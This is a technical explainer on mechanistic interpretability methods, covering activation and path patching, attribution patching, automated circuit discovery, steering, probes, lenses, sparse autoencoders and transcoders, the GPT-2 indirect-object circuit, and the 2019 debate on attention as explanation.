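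Patching between matched prompts can also miss relevant components. In the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", swapping the names changes the answer from Mary to John, but one name still appears twice. Using three different names removes the repetition. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that one head in GPT-2 small, L5H5 (head 5 in layer 5), ranked second of 144 under noising when the corrupted prompt contained no repeated name. With swapped names, it was not in the top 26. The head helps to detect repetition, which is present in both prompts when the names are swapped, so patching does not change that information.

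**The output measure.** If Paris and Rome are the only possible answers, logit differences of 4, −1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 98%, 27% and 88% for Paris. The patch that recovered 0.6 of the logit difference then recovers 0.86 of the probability. Probability also makes equal contributions look unequal. Raising the logit difference from −1 to 0.5 recovers 0.50 of the probability, and raising it by the same amount again recovers only another 0.36. The distortion is worse when the probability of Paris is near zero, where a patch that moves the logit difference from −9 to −6 barely changes the probability. Logit differences are better for comparing components, because components add to the residual stream and so, apart from the rescaling, to the logits. But they don't detect a component that raises the logits of both cities equally, and probability is closer to what a user notices.

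Ablation methods differ in the value they substitute for a component's output. Zero ablation uses zeros, although zero has no special meaning inside the network. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts. This keeps whatever the component adds on every input and removes what varies, but the average may be a vector that no prompt produces. Resampling uses the component's output on another real prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) adopts resampling because zeros and averages may take the network too far from states it could be in. But the resampled value also carries information from the other prompt. If the original prompt is about Paris and the other is about Rome, the measured drop includes new evidence for Rome as well as the loss of evidence for Paris. Averaging the results over several source prompts reduces this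 problem.

### Path patching

Patching a component changes the input of everything that reads from it later. Path patching changes what one receiver gets from one sender and leaves the sender's other connections alone. The residual stream makes this easy, because a receiver's input is a sum. To corrupt only the path from sender $s$ to receiver $r$, one replaces the receiver's input $x_r$, before normalisation, with

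$$x_r' = x_r^{\text{clean}} - o_s^{\text{clean}} + o_s^{\text{corrupted}},$$

where $o_s$ is the sender's output. Every other component still reads the sender's clean output.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In the first, component A affects the answer only through component B. In the second, A affects the answer directly, and B takes A's output as input and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching either component changes the answer in both structures. Corrupting only the direct path from A to the output changes the answer in the second structure but not in the first.

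The number of paths grows roughly with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts over 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2b when each head's query, key, value and output are separate nodes. Researchers therefore usually start from the output, find the heads that affect it directly, and then look only for components that feed into those heads.

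*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the search further by first discarding heads that score low on a quick-to-compute pruning measure. One such measure is based on how much the heads' inputs differ between clean and corrupted prompts. Pruning removed 56% of the search space on average and made path patching 60–93% faster. The resulting circuits overlapped substantially with those from the full search and performed similarly.

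### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient, without running the patch. Let $M$ be the output measure, $h_{\text{base}}$ a component's value in the run one would alter, and $h_{\text{source}}$ its value in the other run. The first-order approximation is

$$M(h_{\text{source}}) - M(h_{\text{base}}) \approx (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\right|_{h_{\text{base}}}.$$

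One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the gradient for every component. Barez and colleagues explain that edge attribution patching uses the same idea to score all of a model's edges with two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. For Gemma-2-2b and 100 prompt pairs, that means 200 forward and 100 backward passes, whereas patching every edge separately would take almost 8 million forward passes.

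The estimate assumes that the slope at the starting point stays the same over the whole change. Suppose the output measure stays at 0 until $h$ reaches 1 and then rises with a slope of 4. Changing $h$ from 0 to 2 raises the measure by 4, but the formula predicts no effect because the slope at $h = 0$ is zero. For the reverse change, from 2 to 0, it predicts a drop of 8, twice the real one.

The integrated-gradients version averages the slope over the whole way from one value to the other:

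$$(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) \cdot \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\right|_{h_{\text{base}} + \alpha (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})} d\alpha.$$

In the example, the slope is 0 for the first half and 4 for the second. The average is 2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct effect of 4. In practice, one averages the gradients at a few points along the way. EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, moves the input embeddings gradually from one prompt to the other, so that the same few passes cover every edge. Because all components then change together, the estimate for any one of them is no longer exact. In an MoE model, the router's selection also switches abruptly when one expert's score overtakes another's. Both versions miss this jump because the gradients on either side of the switch don't reflect it.

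### Automated circuit discovery

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced automatic circuit discovery (ACDC), which turns path patching into a search. The search starts at the output and corrupts each incoming edge in turn, removing the edge if the output measure changes by less than a chosen threshold. Otherwise, it keeps the edge and moves on to the edges that lead into it. The remaining edges form the proposed circuit.

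The procedure is not guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. According to Sun, an exact search is computationally intractable, and the results of approximate methods depend on the output measure and the threshold. The order in which ACDC tests the edges also affects the result. Andersen and colleagues add that automated searches can miss components that lower the logit of the right answer, even though these components are part of how the model arrives at that answer.

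A circuit still needs to be confirmed after it is found, usually by giving every component outside it its corrupted value and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the behaviour. Even a good score does not show that the circuit is unique. Andersen and colleagues used pruning to find a set of heads that did better than the circuit from path patching on a task about completing Python function documentation, although the set lacked some of that circuit's heads.

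### Steering by adding a vector

The vector that researchers add to a hidden state in steering is often the difference between two averages, such as the mean hidden state over prompts with one property ($\mu_A$) minus the mean over prompts without it ($\mu_B$):

$$h' = h + \alpha(\mu_A - \mu_B).$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Because the experiment adds the same vector across many prompts, a successful result shows that the edit works beyond the pair of runs the vector came from. It supports the claim that adding the vector at that layer is enough to change the behaviour. The earlier doubt about whether the model normally works that way grows with $\alpha$, because a large $\alpha$ can take the hidden state well outside its usual range.

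The table compares the methods. Costs are for one prompt pair, except for steering.

| Method | Claim it can support | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | The clean value is enough to restore some of the behaviour in the corrupted run | 2 forward passes, plus 1 per component |
| Noising | The clean run needs this value to keep its behaviour | 2 forward passes, plus 1 per component |
| Zero or mean ablation | The output depends on more than a zero or average value of the component | 1 forward pass, plus 1 per component; the averages need their own passes |
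| Path patching | One component directly affects another or the output | 2 forward passes, plus at least 1 per path |
| ACDC | A subset of edges preserves the output measure, within a threshold | 2 forward passes, plus 1 per edge tested |
| Attribution patching | A component or edge is worth patching | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass in total |
| With integrated gradients | The same, with less error from curvature | A few more forward and backward passes, one pair per point |
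| Steering | Adding a vector is enough to change the behaviour | 1 forward pass per steered prompt; the averages need their own passes |

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit found in a language model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues described this circuit in 2022 in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" and explained most of the behaviour with 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads.

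| Class of heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token and duplicate token | 5 | Pass information about a token to the next position; detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition by a second route, using the output of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring information about the repeated name (the subject, S) to the last token |
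| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the other name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the right name |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Support the right name after ablation of the name movers |

Wang, Variengien and colleagues used path patching to trace the connections between classes of heads, working backwards from the output. They first corrupted the direct path from each head to the logits. This identified the name movers, whose removal lowers the model's preference for the right answer, and the negative name movers, whose removal raises it. They next looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers' attention away from "John". The S-inhibition heads' values depended on the duplicate token and induction heads, and the induction heads' keys depended on the previous token heads. The circuit therefore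 specifies whether a signal enters each head through its queries, keys or values. Attention patterns alone would have shown that the name movers attend to "Mary" but would not have explained why they ignore "John".

The researchers found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers and the model still favoured the right name. Eight other heads now had a direct effect above a 2% threshold, and four of them behaved much like name movers. Patching one head at a time could easily have missed the backup heads.

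Vaidvanathan and colleagues returned to this circuit in 2026 with 1,000 prompt pairs. Their corrupted prompts contained three different names, so there was no repetition to detect. The main name mover, L9H9, was close to the case in which several components are each enough. Restoring its clean value in a corrupted run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than for any other head. Corrupting it in the clean run (noising) lowered the difference by only 0.29, ranking it twelfth. The duplicate token, previous token and induction heads showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising, because their output is of little use unless the heads that depend on it are also working.

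Their results also show that "backup" is a misleading name for three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0), because these contribute about the same whether or not the name movers are ablated. Other backup heads do change after the ablation. The effect of L10H2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from hurting the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But the largest change they report was in L10H7, a negative name mover, whose effect went from −1.25 to 0.27. Much of the apparent backup therefore probably comes from L10H7 no longer suppressing the right name.

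The boundary of the circuit is also less clear than it seemed. Corrupting the 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help while the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong name when it is corrupted. The original account of how the signal passes between classes of heads has held up fairly well, and the circuit remains a standard test case for new methods. Vaidvanathan and colleagues stress that circuits for other models and tasks may not have separate groups with distinct functions, as this one does.

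### Compensation by other components

These numbers show how much noising and ablation can understate a component's contribution when other components compensate for its loss. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect in 2023. Heimersheim and Nanda cite that group's estimate that it replaces about 70% of a component's contribution to the logits, but they argue that the remaining 30% is usually still large enough to notice. For L9H9, the noising effect is only 11% of the denoising effect. A search should still find components with large contributions, but it could miss weaker ones whose remaining effect falls below its threshold.

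Denoising partly avoids this problem because the potential substitutes are also corrupted in a corrupted run, so they can't supply the right answer themselves. This is why L9H9 ranks first under denoising. Denoising fails for heads that work only in combination, so it is worth patching in both directions. A large effect in either direction is a reason to examine a component more closely.

Another response is to remove components in groups. If ablating A and B together does much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, each probably compensates for the loss of the other. But GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and far too many larger sets to test them all. Wang, Variengien and colleagues could test the right group because they already had a hypothesis about what the name movers did. Vaidvanathan and colleagues accept that no exact method controls for every interaction in a large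 model, and suggest using measured interactions to decide which groups to try.

### Values the model would never produce

Even values from real runs can combine into a state that no ordinary prompt would lead to. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a model's natural hidden states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues also measured real interventions in language models, including adding mean differences, and found that the altered hidden states were distributed differently from the natural ones.

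Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if later layers ignore the direction in which the hidden state has moved, because the computation stays the same. They call it "pernicious" if the altered value activates a route that ordinary inputs never use. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that classifies inputs as A or B. The first two units respond to class A, and the third is inactive for every natural input. Adding the mean difference between the classes turns both kinds of class B input into class A, as intended. For one kind, the change comes from the first unit, which class A inputs also use. For the other, it comes entirely from the third unit, but the output does not show this.

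One safeguard is to flag patched values that lie far from the natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers during training), does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural values vary in each direction. It marks a distant value as pernicious if the patch also has a sizeable effect on the output. But patching a component that really matters also has a sizeable effect, so this test can mark a genuine result as pernicious.

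Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can identify the pernicious cases. They planted extra routes in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. These routes stayed inactive on every test prompt but could become active under an intervention. Liu and Chen then switched the routes off again to see which successful interventions had depended on them. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a success through a planted route above a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest natural value scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading successes were, if anything, closer to natural values than the genuine ones. The Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82 across models and tasks, which is too inconsistent for a general filter.

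Liu and Chen got better results from a test further downstream. They repeated each intervention while keeping every later feed-forward neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the preference disappeared. The test scored 0.82 or higher in every model when the planted route drove individual neurons out of their usual range, but it was often little better than guessing when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

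They then applied the test to models without planted routes. No successful full patch of a hidden state relied heavily on out-of-range activity in any of the 11 combinations of model and task. For adding mean differences and for the other standard methods, at most 0.8% of successes did. Training a search to find a direction that produces the desired answer is riskier, since the search can settle on a hidden route. These results are good evidence that ordinary patching on simple prompts rarely succeeds through neurons driven outside their usual range. They are much weaker evidence about unusual combinations, because the same criterion detected at most 2.6% of such cases in the models with planted routes. The test also covered only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it would have missed a hidden route through attention. Because all four models are dense, it might also miss a route through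 an expert that the router would not normally select.

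## What latent representations show, and what they leave open

Copying a whole hidden state from one run into another can show that the state matters for an answer, but not which part of it matters. Even in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, a hidden state is a list of 896 numbers that together encode the topic of the text, its language, the kind of word that should come next and much else. To test a claim about one of these properties, researchers need to read it from the hidden state and then change it without changing the others.

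### Probes and control tasks

For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a text is in Spanish, a linear probe takes a hidden state $h$ and computes the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Researchers run the model on labelled texts, store the hidden states from one layer, fit the direction $w$ and offset $b$ to some of them, and measure accuracy on the others. The language model does not change.

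A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than anything the model has computed. A control task measures this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, A or B, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Hidden states contain the identity of the current word, so a probe with enough parameters can memorise the labels and predict them in new sentences. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a probe recognises nouns with 97% accuracy and predicts the random labels with 70% accuracy, which gives a selectivity of 27 points. A larger probe might reach 98% and 95%. It is more accurate, but its selectivity of only 3 points makes that accuracy poor evidence that the hidden states themselves separate nouns from other words.

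A selective probe can still find the wrong direction. If most of the Spanish texts in the training set are news reports, $w$ will partly separate news from other writing, and an intervention along $w$ will change both the language and the genre.

### Reading through the vocabulary

A probe can detect only properties that someone has labelled. The logit lens needs no labels, because it decodes an intermediate hidden state with the model's own unembedding matrix. Lv and colleagues used it to observe the capital replacing the country's name in GPT-2 small. The method assumes that a direction has the same meaning in the middle of the model as at the end, and this assumption holds less well in earlier layers.

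In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, proposed a correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A small change to the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $t$ alters the final hidden states at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, describes by how much. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) averages this matrix over positions and 1,000 texts and uses the average to decode the hidden state:

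$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{lens}(h_l) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. With the identity matrix in place of $J_l$, this is the logit lens. The derivative for a single prompt would also reflect what the model is doing with the hidden state there. The average brings out the words that such a hidden state tends to make the model produce, now or later.

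For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The basic lens covers only concepts that a single token can name, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Probes and lenses start from a fixed list of possible meanings. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own list. The motivation is that models seem to represent more features than a hidden state has dimensions, so features have to share them. This probably explains why many neurons (the hidden units of a feed-forward network) respond to several unrelated things. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe an encoder and a decoder, which in column notation are

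$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $z$ has many more entries than the hidden state $x$, and almost all of them are zero on any given input. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the second penalises activity, so a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one learned feature. The feature's encoder vector determines when it becomes active, and its decoder vector determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. This loss does not depend on the language model's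 output, so a feature can improve the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

A transcoder has the same form but a different target. Its input $x$ is the input of a feed-forward layer, and its loss compares the decoder's output with the layer's output $m(x)$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert m(x)-\hat{m}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|.$$

An SAE decomposes a hidden state, while a transcoder decomposes the computation that turns a layer's input into what the layer adds to the residual stream. Attribution graphs often use transcoders for this reason.

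### Decodable, used, and used through this direction

A successful reading supports the claim that the property can be decoded. That the model uses the property at this place, for this behaviour, is a further claim. A third is that the model uses it through the particular direction the researcher found. With $v$ as a direction of length 1, there are three common interventions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{erase:}\quad & h' = h-(v\cdot h)\,v\\
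\text{swap:}\quad & h' = h_{\text{base}}+(v\cdot h_{\text{source}}-v\cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v\\
\text{steer:}\quad & h' = h+\alpha v
\end{aligned}$$

Erasing the direction tests whether the model uses the property. If the behaviour survives, one should train a new probe on the altered hidden states. If that probe still succeeds, the property is also present along other directions, and the erasure has not settled whether the model uses it. Swapping the value between runs tests whether the model uses the property through this direction. If it does, the swap should produce the answer that fits the text the value came from, not just spoil the original answer. Steering tests only whether a change along $v$ is enough to change the output, and it can be enough even if ordinary inputs never vary along $v$.

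In GPT-2 small, a property can be decoded from neuron activity that the model cannot use. Each feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons, and $W_{\text{down}}$ turns their activations into an update of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on later computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, compared sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with versions in which the first two names trade places. At the last token in layer 8, they found a direction among these dimensions that clearly separates the two name orders. Swapping its value between runs changed the logit difference by 0%.

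The Anthropic experiments show that a model can also use a property without using the direction in which it is readable. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages and swapped the J-lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question. Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, the passage's language was about equally readable in all these tasks. The model needs information about the language to continue the text, so it must get that information from some other representation.

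### Swaps that open an inactive pathway

Even a successful swap can be misleading. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for France and −1 for Italy, and the second is always 0. Later layers ignore the first coordinate and add four times the second to the preference for Paris over Rome. Since the second coordinate is always 0, this hidden state never affects the answer, and the model must get the country from elsewhere. The table shows the effect of swapping different parts of the French state, (1, 0), into the Italian run, where the state is (−1, 0).

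| Part swapped | State afterwards | Change in preference for Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | +4 |
| Along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −4 |

Along the first diagonal, France has the value 0.71 and Italy −0.71. Moving the state by the difference of 1.41 along that diagonal adds (1, 1). The first coordinate differs between the countries, and the second affects the answer, although no ordinary input changes it. Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction disconnected and the second dormant. A mixture of the two passes the swap test even though the model uses neither to tell the countries apart.

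Distributed alignment search (DAS) is prone to finding such mixtures because it trains a direction by gradient descent until swapping activations along it gives the desired answer. Makelov and colleagues applied it to the name-order sentences, once in the neurons of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. In their results, a 100% reduction means the model on average prefers neither name, and a larger reduction means it prefers the wrong one.

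| Swapped at the last token | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

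Swapping all the neurons slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but swapping a single direction within them removed almost half of it. Most of that effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect under the same test, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as a genuine representation of name order.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks distribute information, and argue that removing the disconnected part would make good explanations fail too. Their example is a toy network from the original paper. Its hidden state for an input $x$ is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the input to the output,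 so replacing its value in a run with input 1 with its value from a run with input 5 gives an output of 5. After Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of this direction, the swap gave only 1.8.

That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect this to make the result worse, but the swap then gives 5 again. It also gives 5 for the misleading direction, an equal mixture of the first two units, because only one direction affects the network's single output. So the toy network does not show whether the test can separate good directions from misleading ones.

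The objections to the experiments are stronger. The intervention changed 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 normally solves 91.6% of these sentences. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that a consistent shift of half the logit difference is large for one component, and that three such components would change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. That direction may have learned only to produce the source's answer.

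The two groups hold similar views, and Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). For explaining ordinary behaviour, the result for the whole layer matters most. Swapping every neuron did not move the answer towards the other name, so the layer does not have the learned direction's effect in ordinary runs, unless two real contributions cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the same cancellation would have to occur in many other layers.

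Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that when one splits a hidden state into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, at least approximately, to the effect of swapping the whole. In the two-dimensional example, the diagonals contribute 4 and −4, and the whole contributes 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect.

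Tanyel and Ayvaz found such excesses in many places. On movie reviews, swapping one DAS direction in the last hidden state of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire state. Most of the excess came from the training objective, which rewards ever larger effects. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, it came close to doing so across 14 models. By this standard, even the accepted residual stream direction in GPT-2 has somewhat too large an effect, 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole state. The excess does not make the direction spurious, but the higher score is no reason to treat it as better evidence than the whole state.

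### Whether learned features are the right units

An SAE or transcoder returns a list of features whether or not the model's computation is organised that way. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the layers they imitate. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron. Neuron features are a minority of the features learned but account for over half of feature activity in late layers. In the Gemma 3 models, their share of late-layer activity rises from 57.9% in the smallest model to 82.8% in the largest.

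The other features seem less closely tied to the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders twice with different random starting points. In most configurations, most of the features that appeared both times were neuron features. A transcoder with a million features had only about 22,000 that recurred. They also compared how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. The cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.3 for both the full transcoder and its neuron features alone, but 0.05 for the rest.

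Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in a layer and trained a linear map to correct their output. This reproduced the layer's output less accurately than a transcoder did, but kept the model's predictions closer to those of the original model. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore has little effect on what the model predicts.

Learned features still have advantages. For 75.6% of a set of two-word phrases, a transcoder had a feature that was active on the phrase in its strongest example, compared with close to zero for neurons. Neuron features are also less common in early layers. All 13 transcoders come from dense models, and the comparison of small changes does not test larger interventions. For MoE models, Shabalin and Piotrowski's advice on transcoder width is effectively not to use transcoders. It would be reasonable to check any explanation based on late-layer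 transcoder features against one based on neurons.

In January 2026, Liu and Deng published a way to predict what an SAE feature does from its weights instead of from the texts on which it is active. Multiplying the feature's decoder vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. Multiplying its encoder vector by the token embeddings shows which input tokens activate it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder vectors match coherent groups of tokens mostly in the first third of the model, and the decoder vectors do so increasingly towards the end. In two Gemma-2 models, only about a quarter of features had a decoder vector that passed the test for a coherent group. That share depends on a threshold the researchers chose, but a list of tokens may not describe the role of many of the other features.

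Liu and Deng then set features to zero on the prompts where they were most active. In 88–100% of comparisons, removing a feature with a clear token meaning changed the logit of its top token more than removing a feature of similar size without a clear meaning. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. The weights can therefore predict an effect on the output, at least for features with a clear meaning and on prompts that strongly activate them.

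### Reading and intervening on a deployed model

The Anthropic study pairs reading with intervention in this way on models that people use. On the spider prompt, the researchers swapped the hidden state's coordinates along the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered 6 legs instead of 8. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, this kind of swap made the answer that matched the swapped-in concept the model's top answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for Haiku 4.5.

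The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so we should expect that adding "ant" can make a model output "ant". The answer "6" is better evidence because the model still had to get from the animal to its number of legs. But the "ant" direction might already contain some of "6". To check, Anthropic's researchers also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the number came from a later step.

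The researchers also built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens. They averaged the hidden states over prompts that implied the concept and subtracted the average over all concepts. They then split this direction into a part made up of 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted on 28% of prompts, and on only 6% when the researchers held the J-lens part of later hidden states at its original values. Most of what a probe picks up may therefore have little to do with how the model reaches its answer.

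These exchanges happen within one run. The altered hidden state does not come from a real prompt about ants, so the concerns about unnatural values apply. Researchers outside Anthropic also cannot repeat the experiments on Claude itself, because its weights are not public.

### How information arrives and what reads it

Comparing readings from before and after each component can narrow down where information enters a hidden state. Wu and colleagues did this for name order in GPT-2 small. Swaps along a learned direction in the last token's hidden state produced the intended answer about 11% of the time before layer 8 and about 69% after it. The figure was about 48% for the output of the layer's attention part and close to zero for the output of its feed-forward part, so most of the information arrives through attention. But no single head in the layer scored above about 0%, and the readings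 do not show which earlier tokens the heads took the information from.

It is even harder to tell which component uses the information next. Erasing a direction removes it for every later component, and the J-lens averages over all the paths to the output. Liu and Deng calculate how a feature would change the queries and keys of each head in the next layer. The effect of this change on a given prompt depends on the other tokens, so one also needs the attention pattern. In an MoE layer, the router might not send the token to an expert whose weights would respond strongly to the feature.

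## What attention patterns show, and what they leave open

Information in the hidden state at "France" can reach the last token only through attention. In 2019, researchers debated whether a head's attention weights, which sum to one, can be read as each token's share of the credit for a model's answer. The models they used were much simpler than today's.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

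In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) drew their main conclusions from recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier used the average to decide, for example, whether a film review was positive. If "brilliant" got most of the weight, people tended to conclude that this word had produced the label.

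Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the change in the output after removing it. These two measures agreed well with each other but only weakly with attention. The researchers then replaced the attention weights, one text at a time, without changing the rest of the trained network. They shuffled the weights, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the prediction. For many texts, they found such weights easily.

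Two attention patterns can give the same prediction even when they put weight on entirely different words. Suppose each word contributes one number to a classifier's score, and three words have the numbers 1, 3 and 2. Attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a weighted average of 2, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the comparison with other measures convincing but objected to the replaced weights. The average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so very many sets of weights can produce the same score, and a separate search for each text can choose any of them. No trained network had produced the alternative weights. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one, and that nobody had measured how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs.

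Wiegreffe and Pinter first forced the attention weights to be equal. On two sets of news articles, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. The network hardly needs attention for these tasks, so replacing the weights there proves little. On the four remaining datasets, they trained complete networks to match the original predictions while using different attention weights. The resulting weights were clearly different, and the F1 scores stayed within 0.01 of the originals, so Jain and Wallace's main finding did not depend on searching for alternative weights separately for each text.

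Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights carry information about which words matter, they should improve this network's predictions. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes (hospital notes) | Anaemia (hospital notes) | Single sentences (sentiment) | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
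| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, while the alternative ones did serious damage on three of the four. (The diabetes comparison is not quite fair, because the network that supplied the alternative weights had itself dropped to 0.690.)

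Jain and Wallace showed that different attention weights can produce the same prediction, so finding a pattern alongside a prediction does not establish that the pattern is the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained weights are not arbitrary, since another network can use the information they contain about the words. They also conceded that alternative patterns should worry anyone who wants one faithful account of how the network gets from input to output.

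Asking whether "attention" explains an answer is too coarse for a large language model. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 1,536 attention heads, and later layers process whatever each head adds to the residual stream. Researchers now study one head and one behaviour at a time. They ask why the head attends to a position, what it copies from there, and how the output changes when they alter the attention pattern or the copied information.

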